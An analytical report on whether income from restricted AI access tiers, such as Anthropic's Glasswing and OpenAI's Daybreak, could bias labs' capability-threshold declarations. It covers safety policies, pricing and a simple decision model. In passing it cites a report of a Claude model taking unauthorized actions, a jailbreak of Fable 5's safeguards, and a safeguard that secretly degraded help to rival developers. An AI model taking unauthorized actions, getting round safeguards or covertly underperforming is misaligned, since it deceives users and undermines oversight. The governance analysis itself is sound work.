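# Do profitable safety restrictions bias AI labs' later decisions about capability thresholds?

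## What are safety tiers and capability thresholds, and who decides when a model has crossed one?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network unaided. Each company's published safety policy lists the levels of ability that concern it, called capability thresholds, and the stronger safeguards required once a model reaches one. A threshold decision is the company's formal judgement that a model has, has not, or may have crossed a threshold.

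A safety tier is a level of access to a model that a lab sets for safety reasons, with its own safeguards, customer checks and price. A tier open only to vetted customers is a restricted tier. For example, the public version of a model might block questions about dangerous pathogens, including some that vaccine researchers have good reason to ask. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records an October 2024 plan for such cases, under which it would vet partners for trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use, then adjust the safeguards for those that pass. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

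A decision that a model has crossed a capability threshold creates a need for safeguards, and restricted access counts as one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives three kinds of argument that a dangerous model is safe enough to deploy despite malicious users: the model reliably refuses harmful requests, monitoring catches misuse in time, or the people who get access will not misuse it. OpenAI calls the third "trust-based access", and identity checks and established customer relationships support it. Selling access only to vetted customers is therefore both a way to meet the need for safeguards and a source of revenue.

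### What counts as crossing

OpenAI defines two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of ability it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High when it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, either by running a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if, with the right tools, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can take a broad goal, invent a new plan of attack against hardened targets and carry it out.

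OpenAI can release a model at High to customers once it judges the model's safeguards sufficient. At Critical, it requires safeguards even during development, and under the 2025 text it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, repeats the two cyber definitions almost word for word as "Tier 2" and "Tier 3". But its threshold for serious harm is far lower. It is set at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework sets it at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

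Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems well placed to commit sabotage, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, so Anthropic can restrict a model on cybersecurity grounds without making any threshold decision under this policy.

The automated-research threshold is the hardest of the four to define. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts it as crossed if there is "dramatic acceleration". For this, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall AI capabilities to improve at double both the rate it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.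 It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring further acceleration.

Because progress multiplies, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings 3 times as much computing power and algorithms 3 times as efficient, for an "effective scaleup" of 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth of progress, or 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

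The word "expect" also lets the company declare the threshold crossed based on a forecast about the pace of research, which no test of a single model can settle. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared the threshold met on that basis in November 2026.

### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic explains its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. Staff with expertise in each danger assess the risks and write the draft, including their view on whether the company has crossed any threshold. Colleagues then check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, receive the draft and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow.

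The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, receive the decision, along with the report and the internal comments, only after it is made. They generally have no vote. But both must approve a decision to go ahead if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little to the danger other companies' models already pose.

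Outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic has concluded that a model in the report crosses the automated-research threshold, and only if the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly, so the verdict comes after the two executives have decided. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that no model has crossed the threshold, it has no duty to let an outsider check that conclusion. The Trust can still request a review in that case, because since April 2026 it has had the power to request one for any risk report.

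Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, reviews major contracts such as deployment partnerships, interprets the policy's terms and proposes changes to it. Someone has to check contracts against the policy, and the officer may be the right person, but this gives one person a role in both safety judgements and commercial agreements. Employees provide some checks, since at least 200 of them see the unredacted report and staff can report breaches anonymously. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its judgements were right.

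### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

At OpenAI, the process starts with automated tests. For each test, staff set an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score that suggests the model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can either decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside evaluators. If the model has crossed it, the group reviews another report on the planned safeguards and recommends whether to deploy.

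"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can act without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". A committee of the board can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. OpenAI has outsiders test a model's abilities when it judges that a deployment warrants it and suitable testers are available.

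Both companies have recently given outside evaluators more access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announces a pilot in which four organisations examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Such evaluators have no vote under the decision procedures described above.

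Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar. Its thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and staff run "early warning" tests meant to alert them before a model reaches one. In the February 2025 version, Google assigned internal councils, also made up of company staff, to approve response plans. One of these is Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

### Where judgement enters

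Much of the room for judgement comes from the wording. "Reasonably hardened", "many" and "plausible" have no numbers attached, and Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold twice within five months of the policy's rewrite in February 2026. The February version set the threshold at compressing two years of AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that this meant progress in overall capabilities, so doubling researcher productivity would not be enough. In July it excluded cases where progress holds steady or slows, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The stated reason is coherent. The threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and AI gains that merely offset a slowdown elsewhere are not evidence of that. Still, each change ruled out an easier way of meeting the threshold.

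Informed people can also read the same evidence differently. The evaluation group METR had extensive access to Anthropic's private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

Labs also choose their own tests and decide how much effort to put into drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic's earliest policy fixed some of this in advance, including the share of computing power to use for that purpose and a sixfold safety buffer. It dropped these details in October 2024, arguing that particular methods go out of date, and its current policy doesn't specify in detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. Testing with too little effort makes a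 model look safer than it is. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

OpenAI guards against this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, and by treating any score as a lower bound on what the model can do. Setting scores in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result, although the final decision rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. Who does the testing also matters. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

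Tests can often show that a model lacks an ability, but OpenAI points out that passing them all does not prove a model has reached the threshold. A lab can therefore be left unsure whether a model has crossed. OpenAI writes that in such cases it has treated models as having crossed, even without direct evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier research threshold, but conceded that ruling out a crossing took assessments "more subjective than we would like" and published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Both approaches are defensible, but on similar evidence one lab records a crossing and the other does not, so a count of crossings partly reflects how each lab handles uncertainty.

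Finally, the companies can rewrite the policies. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership decides, as it does on deployments. The people who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore have a large say in where that threshold is set.

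Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite turned the most demanding requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that the world may be less safe if a careful company stops while careless ones continue. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". That is a fair description of what Anthropic must do if it crosses a threshold while its rivals continue developing their models, but it is too broad for the policy as a whole, which still includes procedural duties and promises to delay in certain competitive situations.

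OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that a rewrite was under way by August 2026, after a model had come close to the Critical cyber threshold. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a company revising its rules at that point was being prudent or looking for leeway.

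A lab can also hold a model back when no threshold requires it to. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Lotz (2026) lists paused launches among the company's voluntary practices in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

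This discretion matters more when labs have a financial stake in the result. A lab with a restricted tier earns money from a restriction that rests on its own judgement that the model is dangerous, and the same executives go on to judge the next model. Over-declaration is when a lab declares a threshold crossed but an impartial assessor with the same evidence would not. Under-declaration is when the lab declares a threshold not crossed but the assessor would say it was. Does the money from restricted access push labs towards either mistake, and if so, which one?

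## How does restricting a model earn a lab money, and what does it cost?

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell restricted tiers. Anthropic's began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme for organisations responsible for critical software. It gave them access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved customers OpenAI's ordinary models with looser safeguards for defensive security work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specially for cybersecurity, which customers can use to build working attacks for authorised tests. Both companies also run smaller programmes for biologists.

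### What vetted customers pay

Labs charge by the token, a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. They charge less for the text customers send (input) than for the text the model writes (output). The table gives the list prices in dollars per million tokens, next to those of the closest model on general sale at the time.

| Restricted tier | Input / output | Closest public model | Input / output | Output price against public model |
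|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | $25 / $125 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $5 / $25 | 5 times |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | $10 / $50 | Claude Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | Same |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | $8 / $40 | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Same |
| Daybreak Blue (GPT-5.6 Sol), September 2026 | $4 / $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | Same |
| Daybreak Red (GPT-5.6-Cyber), September 2026 | $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | 3.75 times |
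| Daybreak Red (GPT-6 Cyber), November 2026 | $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | 2 times |

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* page gives the first price, and *OpenAI's Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model*, from the research firm Forrester, makes the comparison with Opus 4.7. Nobody can tell how much of the fivefold price difference was for exclusivity and how much for ability, because Mythos Preview was much stronger than Opus 4.7 and had no public version.

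In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms, which allows a cleaner comparison. The public form, Fable 5, passes most requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The restricted form, Mythos 5, is available by invitation only and has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Both cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5* documentation confirms that they share the same pricing. Anthropic cut both prices equally in November, according to CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending. So the restricted version carries no premium over the public one. Fable 5 cost twice as much as the Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, but public customers paid that price too.

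OpenAI charges no premium for Blue either, since Blue customers pay the ordinary rate for an ordinary model, but it does charge one for Red. Press coverage of Red's August launch compared $75 for its output with $30 for Blue's. Both figures were right at the time, as Kharisma (2026), in *GPT-5.6-Cyber pricing*, recorded a public price of $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol that month. OpenAI then put Sol on promotion. Its developer price list from September and its enterprise rate card from October both show $75 for Red and $20 for Blue, so the gap widened because the ordinary model got cheaper. A later OpenAI price list shows GPT-6 Cyber at twice the price of GPT-6 Astra, the company's most expensive general model at the time.

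Customers who pay the premium get a model that will do much more. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of requests such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login system, compared with 1.5% for the public GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Blue access, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Stack. OpenAI had also trained the model for these tasks, as well as making it refuse less, and it may cost more to run, so the premium is an upper limit on what customers pay for permission alone. OpenAI does not charge a premium on every restricted model. In October it listed GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for approved life-science organisations, at one and a half times the price of Astra, but its later developer list has GPT-6 Rosalind at the same price as Astra.

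A lab that restricts a model gives up sales to everyone else, so the size of the premium it can charge matters. Suppose a lab could sell a model to anyone at $50 per million output tokens, or only to a few vetted customers at $125. Restricting the model brings in more revenue only if those customers buy more than 40% (50/125) as many tokens as the whole market would have bought at $50. That threshold rises to 50% if the restricted price is only double, and to 100% if there is no premium. A few dozen organisations are unlikely to buy that much, so it is hard to justify withholding a model from everyone else on the basis of direct revenue.

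If a lab instead sells two versions side by side, it keeps its public customers. The restricted version adds revenue, even at the same price per token, because it brings in work that the public version would block.

### Customers, credits and discounts

Anthropic launched Glasswing with eleven named outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. By November, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through standing verification programmes instead of waiting for an invitation.

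OpenAI aimed for more customers from the start. In April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces by September. Forrester found Daybreak more focused on "commercial realities" than Glasswing, and listed nine large financial companies, including Bank of America, BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, among OpenAI's named customers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model*, reported that the chief revenue officer now leads the sales effort and that GPT-6 Cyber was OpenAI's fourth cybersecurity model of the year.

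These customers can spend a lot, because they pay for every token and a security scan may run several copies of a model on the same code, one looking for flaws, another testing them and a third writing repairs. Forrester, an analyst firm, expected large companies to budget between $250,000 and more than $2 million for Daybreak per major body of code, on top of the security software they already buy. That estimate is rough at best, since it was made before OpenAI had published a price for its cyber models.

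Both labs also give a lot away. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. If the credits were split evenly among the first fifty or so organisations, each would get about $2 million, so some participants may have paid little or nothing for months.

OpenAI's subsidy is ten times as large. In September 2026 it committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It is giving priority to water and electricity companies, local governments and community banks. The 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces would have to spend an average of $500,000 each over the same six months for paid Daybreak sales to match the subsidy.

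The headline sums overstate what the labs lose. The computing power needed to honour a credit may cost the lab much less than the list price, and an organisation that rebuilds its security work around a free model may later become a paying customer. But the sums are large enough that either tier could be running at a loss for now.

The discounts for governments are more selective. Under an agreement announced in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), every verified US government body can get Daybreak Blue, which carries no premium, at half price for 27 months. Those that want Daybreak Red, which does carry a premium, must request it separately and pay the standard commercial rate.

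### Gains that don't appear in the price

If the direct revenue is uncertain, the indirect gains may matter more. One is protection against distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on an expensive model's answers and copies much of its ability for far less than it cost to develop. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay in the business strategy newsletter Stratechery, argues that distillation is the main threat to the labs' finances because they have together lost tens of billions of dollars building models that open competitors, mostly Chinese, then distil and turn into a commodity.

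Labs are under pressure to lower prices. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80% and that of the middle one by 20%, while customers were comparing them with cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). It later discounted the strongest model too.

Distillation requires a very large number of answers, and a lab that has checked every customer can more easily notice someone collecting them. Anthropic applies a weaker form of this protection to its public model. When Fable 5's filters flag possible distillation, Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a rival collects answers from a less capable model. Anthropic says it does this for safety, because a copy could reach the public without safeguards. That reason is sound, but the measure also protects Anthropic's prices, whether or not safety was the deciding reason.

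Restriction also helps a lab that is short of computing power, as Anthropic was when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic included the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then planned to charge separately for it until there was enough capacity to put it back. Such a lab loses little by turning customers away, because the same chips can serve someone else. It may even gain, since some customers pay far more for the same computing power. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription could buy $8,000 worth of Claude tokens. A subscriber who used them all would pay 2.5% of the list price, while a Glasswing customer who had run out of credits would pay the full price. But this gain lasts only as long as the shortage, and a lab doesn't need a safety tier to get it, since it can ration a model openly on grounds of capacity, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

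A third gain comes from refusing to help competitors. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that, without telling the user, made the model worse at building frontier language models, for example at designing the systems that train them. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that speeding up other developers was dangerous because they might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards.

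*Behold Mythos!*, in the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, reports that researchers were furious, mostly about the secrecy. Anthropic quickly changed the rule so that users see when the model refuses a request or passes it to a weaker model. It kept the limit itself, which the newsletter compared to Microsoft forbidding developers to use Windows to write competing software. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, so the safeguard gave the company a way to enforce an existing commercial rule. Of the measures launched with Fable 5, this one has the most obvious benefit to Anthropic and a danger that outsiders would find hard to check.

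Customer data could be valuable too. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all customers' traffic for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero-retention contracts. It says it needs the data to detect attacks spread over many requests, logs all human access to it and won't train models on it. Stratechery replied that nothing prevents Anthropic from training on the data later, and predicted that it would, because records of real use are among the best material for improving a model.

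Anthropic has since moved away from holding customers' data itself. By November it was preparing a system that runs its automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. In the meantime, it let eligible cybersecurity customers who already had a no-retention agreement keep it for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic could still gain from training on the data it retains, but there is no evidence so far that it has done so.

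Restricted models can also draw customers towards a lab's own products. Stratechery expected labs to limit direct access to their models, citing safety, and offer the abilities through specialised tools. It reasoned that a company that owns the tool is harder to replace than one that supplies the model behind it. In the spring, Forrester saw OpenAI doing the opposite, supplying models while established security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks built the products. OpenAI's partners now offer more than 35 products and services that use Daybreak models, but OpenAI has also planned its own product for running GPT-6 Cyber. Forlini reports that this product will give OpenAI more oversight of how customers use the model. Anthropic's own security product, Claude Security, runs on Mythos 5.2.

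Finally, restricting a model may improve a lab's reputation. Fortune (2026) called Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview unusual for a company worth about $380 billion that was preparing to go public, but said it "could pay off in the long run". A company that calls its model too dangerous to release also tells buyers that the model is exceptionally capable. Withholding a model may also attract staff. Stratechery credits Anthropic's sense of mission with drawing many researchers away from OpenAI.

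Membership of a restricted tier itself appeals to large customers. According to CloudZero, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to companies in Daybreak before anyone else because it had rated the model Critical for cyber risk. Those companies could use a general-purpose model before their competitors, for much more than security work. OpenAI's decision to rate the model Critical therefore made membership more valuable.

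None of this shows how much money a lab's reputation is worth, and a strict stance on safety can also lose a lab customers. In February 2026 the US president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the defence department declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Stratechery, the dispute was over Anthropic's demand for tighter controls on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

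Stratechery argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and that every policy that follows from them also "happens to be great for business". The essay makes a good case that safety and business interests often coincide, but "every" is an overstatement, because several of the policies have cost Anthropic sales.

### What restriction costs

The most direct cost of restricting a model is lost sales. From April to June 2026, Anthropic made its best model available to only a small group of organisations. Outsiders can't quantify the lost sales because they don't know how much other customers would have bought or whether Anthropic had the computing power to serve them.

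After a public version comes out, the loss is limited to the requests that the safeguards block, some of which are harmless. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. But most requests about biology and chemistry went to the weaker model, so biologists who paid double the Opus price often got answers from Opus. Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and expected fewer false alarms over time.

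By November the safeguards appeared to do little harm to ordinary scientific work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. In cybersecurity, the public version still blocks much of what professionals want. The lab loses money if they leave, but gains if they apply for the restricted tier.

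Keeping customer data seems to have put some buyers off. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, lists Fable's data retention among the reasons, but he also mentions unpopular Opus models, strong competition from Astra and a possible summer lull. The effect of retention alone is therefore unknown. Anthropic treats retention as a real problem and discusses it in its share prospectus. Its next general model, Claude Opus 5, came without data retention and at a lower price than Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* presented these changes as an answer to complaints about Fable.

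The most abrupt loss came within days of the June launch, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

The order gave no details of the security concern. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026), Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration and was unimpressed, because the technique had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find on their own. According to Stratechery, the report of the jailbreak apparently came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and a major supplier of its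 computing power.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls after more than two weeks, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Mythos 5 came back first for government-approved US organisations, a serious limit for a programme with partners in more than fifteen countries.

It's debatable whether this was a cost of restricting the model. A weakness in the public version seems to have triggered the order, so Anthropic might have avoided it by keeping the whole model restricted for longer. But the order also shut down Mythos 5, the restricted tier. Anthropic had vetted its users, but that gave no protection because the order was based on nationality. And a government has more reason to step in when safeguards fail if the company has described its own model as dangerous. Anthropic now warns investors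 that similar orders could follow and could cause "significant reputational harm", according to the Reuters report *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026).

### What the accounts disclose

Neither lab appears to report the revenue of its restricted tiers separately. OpenAI's announcements about Daybreak give prices, customer numbers and the size of the subsidy, but not sales. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a US company must publish before it sells shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. The results that Mowshowitz sets out are for the whole company: $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter, an adjusted operating margin of 11%, and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Reuters' report on the prospectus describes the risk from government action but does not give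 the cost of the June suspension.

A rough calculation suggests that Glasswing's direct sales are a small part of Anthropic's revenue. If each of about 200 organisations spent $2 million a year, near the top of the range Forrester gave for Daybreak, Glasswing would bring in $400 million. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would bring in about $67 billion a year, so Glasswing would account for roughly 0.6%. To reach 5%, each organisation would have to spend about $17 million a year. The true figure could differ a good deal, because some partners are among the largest companies in the world and the verification programmes have since admitted others. Daybreak could bring in more, because it has about ten times as many approved customers and charges a premium for Red, although many of its members are small or subsidised.

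Separate figures for each tier would show how much vetted customers pay, but would leave out most of the indirect gains. A company's accounts don't separately record sales it kept by making its model harder to copy, or contracts it won because buyers had heard that the model was too dangerous to release.

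## Which way would that money push the next threshold decision?

Income from a restricted tier can push a lab towards either mistake, depending on how the next declaration would affect that income. Some simple arithmetic shows how, though the numbers are only illustrative and there is no sign that any lab decides by formula.

### An illustration

Suppose a lab believes with probability *p* that its new model is over a danger threshold. If the model is over the threshold and the lab sells it to everyone, the lab loses *L* through lawsuits, lost customers and government action. If the lab sells only to vetted customers, it avoids that loss and its profit otherwise changes by *G*. *G* is negative when the lab gives up more in public sales than it earns from vetted customers.

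Selling to everyone has an expected loss of pL, so the lab does better by restricting when p is greater than −G/L. With L = 100 and G = −20, the cut-off is 0.20, so the lab sells openly at a 15% chance of danger and restricts at 25%. If restricting instead brings a net gain (G = 5), the cut-off falls below zero, and the lab restricts at any p, even if it is sure the model is harmless.

Suppose the lab already has a tier worth *T*, and its next model might cross a higher threshold. If declaring that threshold crossed would end the tier, the lab declares only when the probability of danger, *p*, is greater than *T/L*. With *L* at 100, raising *T* from 10 to 40 raises that cut-off from 0.10 to 0.40. If declaring would instead replace the old tier with a new one, *T* in the formula becomes the old tier's value minus the new one's.

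| What the lab is deciding (L = 100) | Lab acts when p is above |
|---|---|
| Restrict, at a net cost of 20 | 0.20 |
| Restrict, at a net gain of 5 | Any p |
| Declare, ending a tier worth 10 | 0.10 |
| Declare, ending a tier worth 40 | 0.40 |
| Declare, replacing a tier worth 40 with one worth 35 | 0.05 |
| Declare, replacing a tier worth 40 with one worth 50 | Any p |

G can be positive for reasons unrelated to safety or tiers. Many of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected labs to reserve models that speed up AI research for internal use. One thought $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Another expected labs to hold such models back because releasing them would be uneconomical and would expose them to distillation.

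The sign of T is harder to determine, because a real declaration can both cost a lab money and help its tier. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (December 2025) described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe, which made a declaration sound like the loss of a product. OpenAI first declared a model Critical in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that it released the model broadly two days after announcing the designation. It reserved the most advanced cybersecurity abilities for a group of testers, with Daybreak Blue customers to follow. Because OpenAI judged which safeguards were sufficient, it had a large say in how much its declaration would cost.

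Anthropic's policy links declarations to tiers more loosely, since none of its thresholds automatically ends a tier. At the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic promises protections that include access controls for trusted users, so a tier is part of the response. The research threshold brings more security work, fuller logging of AI development and, in some cases, outside review. The policy requires a long delay mainly if Anthropic has a model over that threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it.

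Anthropic can also open a vetted-access tier without declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. In June 2026 it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, but its *System Card* (2026) still announced a vetted-access programme for biologists. When a tier earns the same whichever way the decision goes, its income gives the lab no reason to declare a threshold crossed when it hasn't been.

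Direct sales to vetted customers also appear to be small beside a lab's total revenue, so general sales are usually the larger sum at stake. A lab has a financial incentive to over-declare, though probably a weak one, if a declaration lets the public version go ahead and moves the extra abilities to a tier for vetted customers. The incentive is to under-declare, and is stronger, if a declaration would hold up the public version. A delay may also lose the lab its lead. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) used an economic model of three competing labs and found that they rushed through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Most of the pressure to rush came from competition for commercial leadership.

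A lab that sells itself on safety has more to lose if people discover that it missed a danger, which discourages under-declaration. If its reputation raises that loss, L, from 100 to 200, the cut-off for a tier worth 40 falls from 0.40 to 0.20.

### A different cut-off or a different estimate?

Money can change a lab's decision without changing anyone's view of the evidence. Suppose a lab honestly estimates p at 0.25. It declares if the tier is worth 10 and stays silent if the tier is worth 40, though its scientists would give the same estimate in both cases. Now suppose the tier is worth 10, with a cut-off of 0.10, but hopeful testers persuade themselves that p is 0.08. The lab again stays silent, this time because it has misjudged the model.

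The two faults need different remedies. A lab can keep the cut-off from shifting by setting it in advance or by giving the decision to someone with no stake in the tier. Neither step helps if the estimate is wrong, because an impartial decision-maker would still be working from biased evidence. Correcting the estimate requires someone else to test the model or check the analysis.

Outsiders have a hard time telling the two apart because labs rarely publish either number. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 0% on quantifying its risk tolerance. The company referred to abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, but didn't give a probability or an amount of harm.

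The companies' wording gives some idea of the cut-off. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Before settling the question, it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules. That is a low cut-off, at least for taking precautions. In one system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having crossed the lower of its two biological thresholds, although it found this "difficult to say with full confidence". It decided that the model had not crossed the higher one, but conceded that this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models.

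There are innocent explanations for that difference. The evidence for the lower threshold may have been stronger, and Anthropic already had the safeguards for it, so treating the model as having crossed it added little burden. But that burden has no bearing on whether a model has a given ability. If a lab treats doubt as a crossing only when doing so adds little burden, the burden has affected its decision.

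### Where the money could have an effect

The money could influence a lab's choice of tests, particularly once models do so well on the old ones that the scores stop being informative. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to rely on other evidence, including a survey of its own staff. METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of one respondent, who had never directly given the answer the company reported. A survey of Mythos Preview users had only 18 respondents. With so few, the result depends heavily on who is surveyed and how the question is worded, so a lab that hoped for a certain verdict could bias the evidence through those choices without falsifying any results.

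Ambiguous results leave even more room. The LessWrong essay *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* works through Anthropic's decision that Mythos Preview had not doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's measure of the acceleration ran from 1.86 to 4.3 times, depending on where the analyst took the faster trend to begin, so the threshold of 2 lay inside the range. Staff using the model estimated that it made them 4 times as productive. To turn that into a rate of progress, one needs to know how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, a quantity called the elasticity. Progress speeds up by 4 raised to the power of the elasticity:

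- At an elasticity of 0.3, progress is about 1.5 times as fast, well below the threshold.
- At 0.5, it is exactly 2 times as fast.
- At 0.6, it is about 2.3 times as fast, which is over the threshold.

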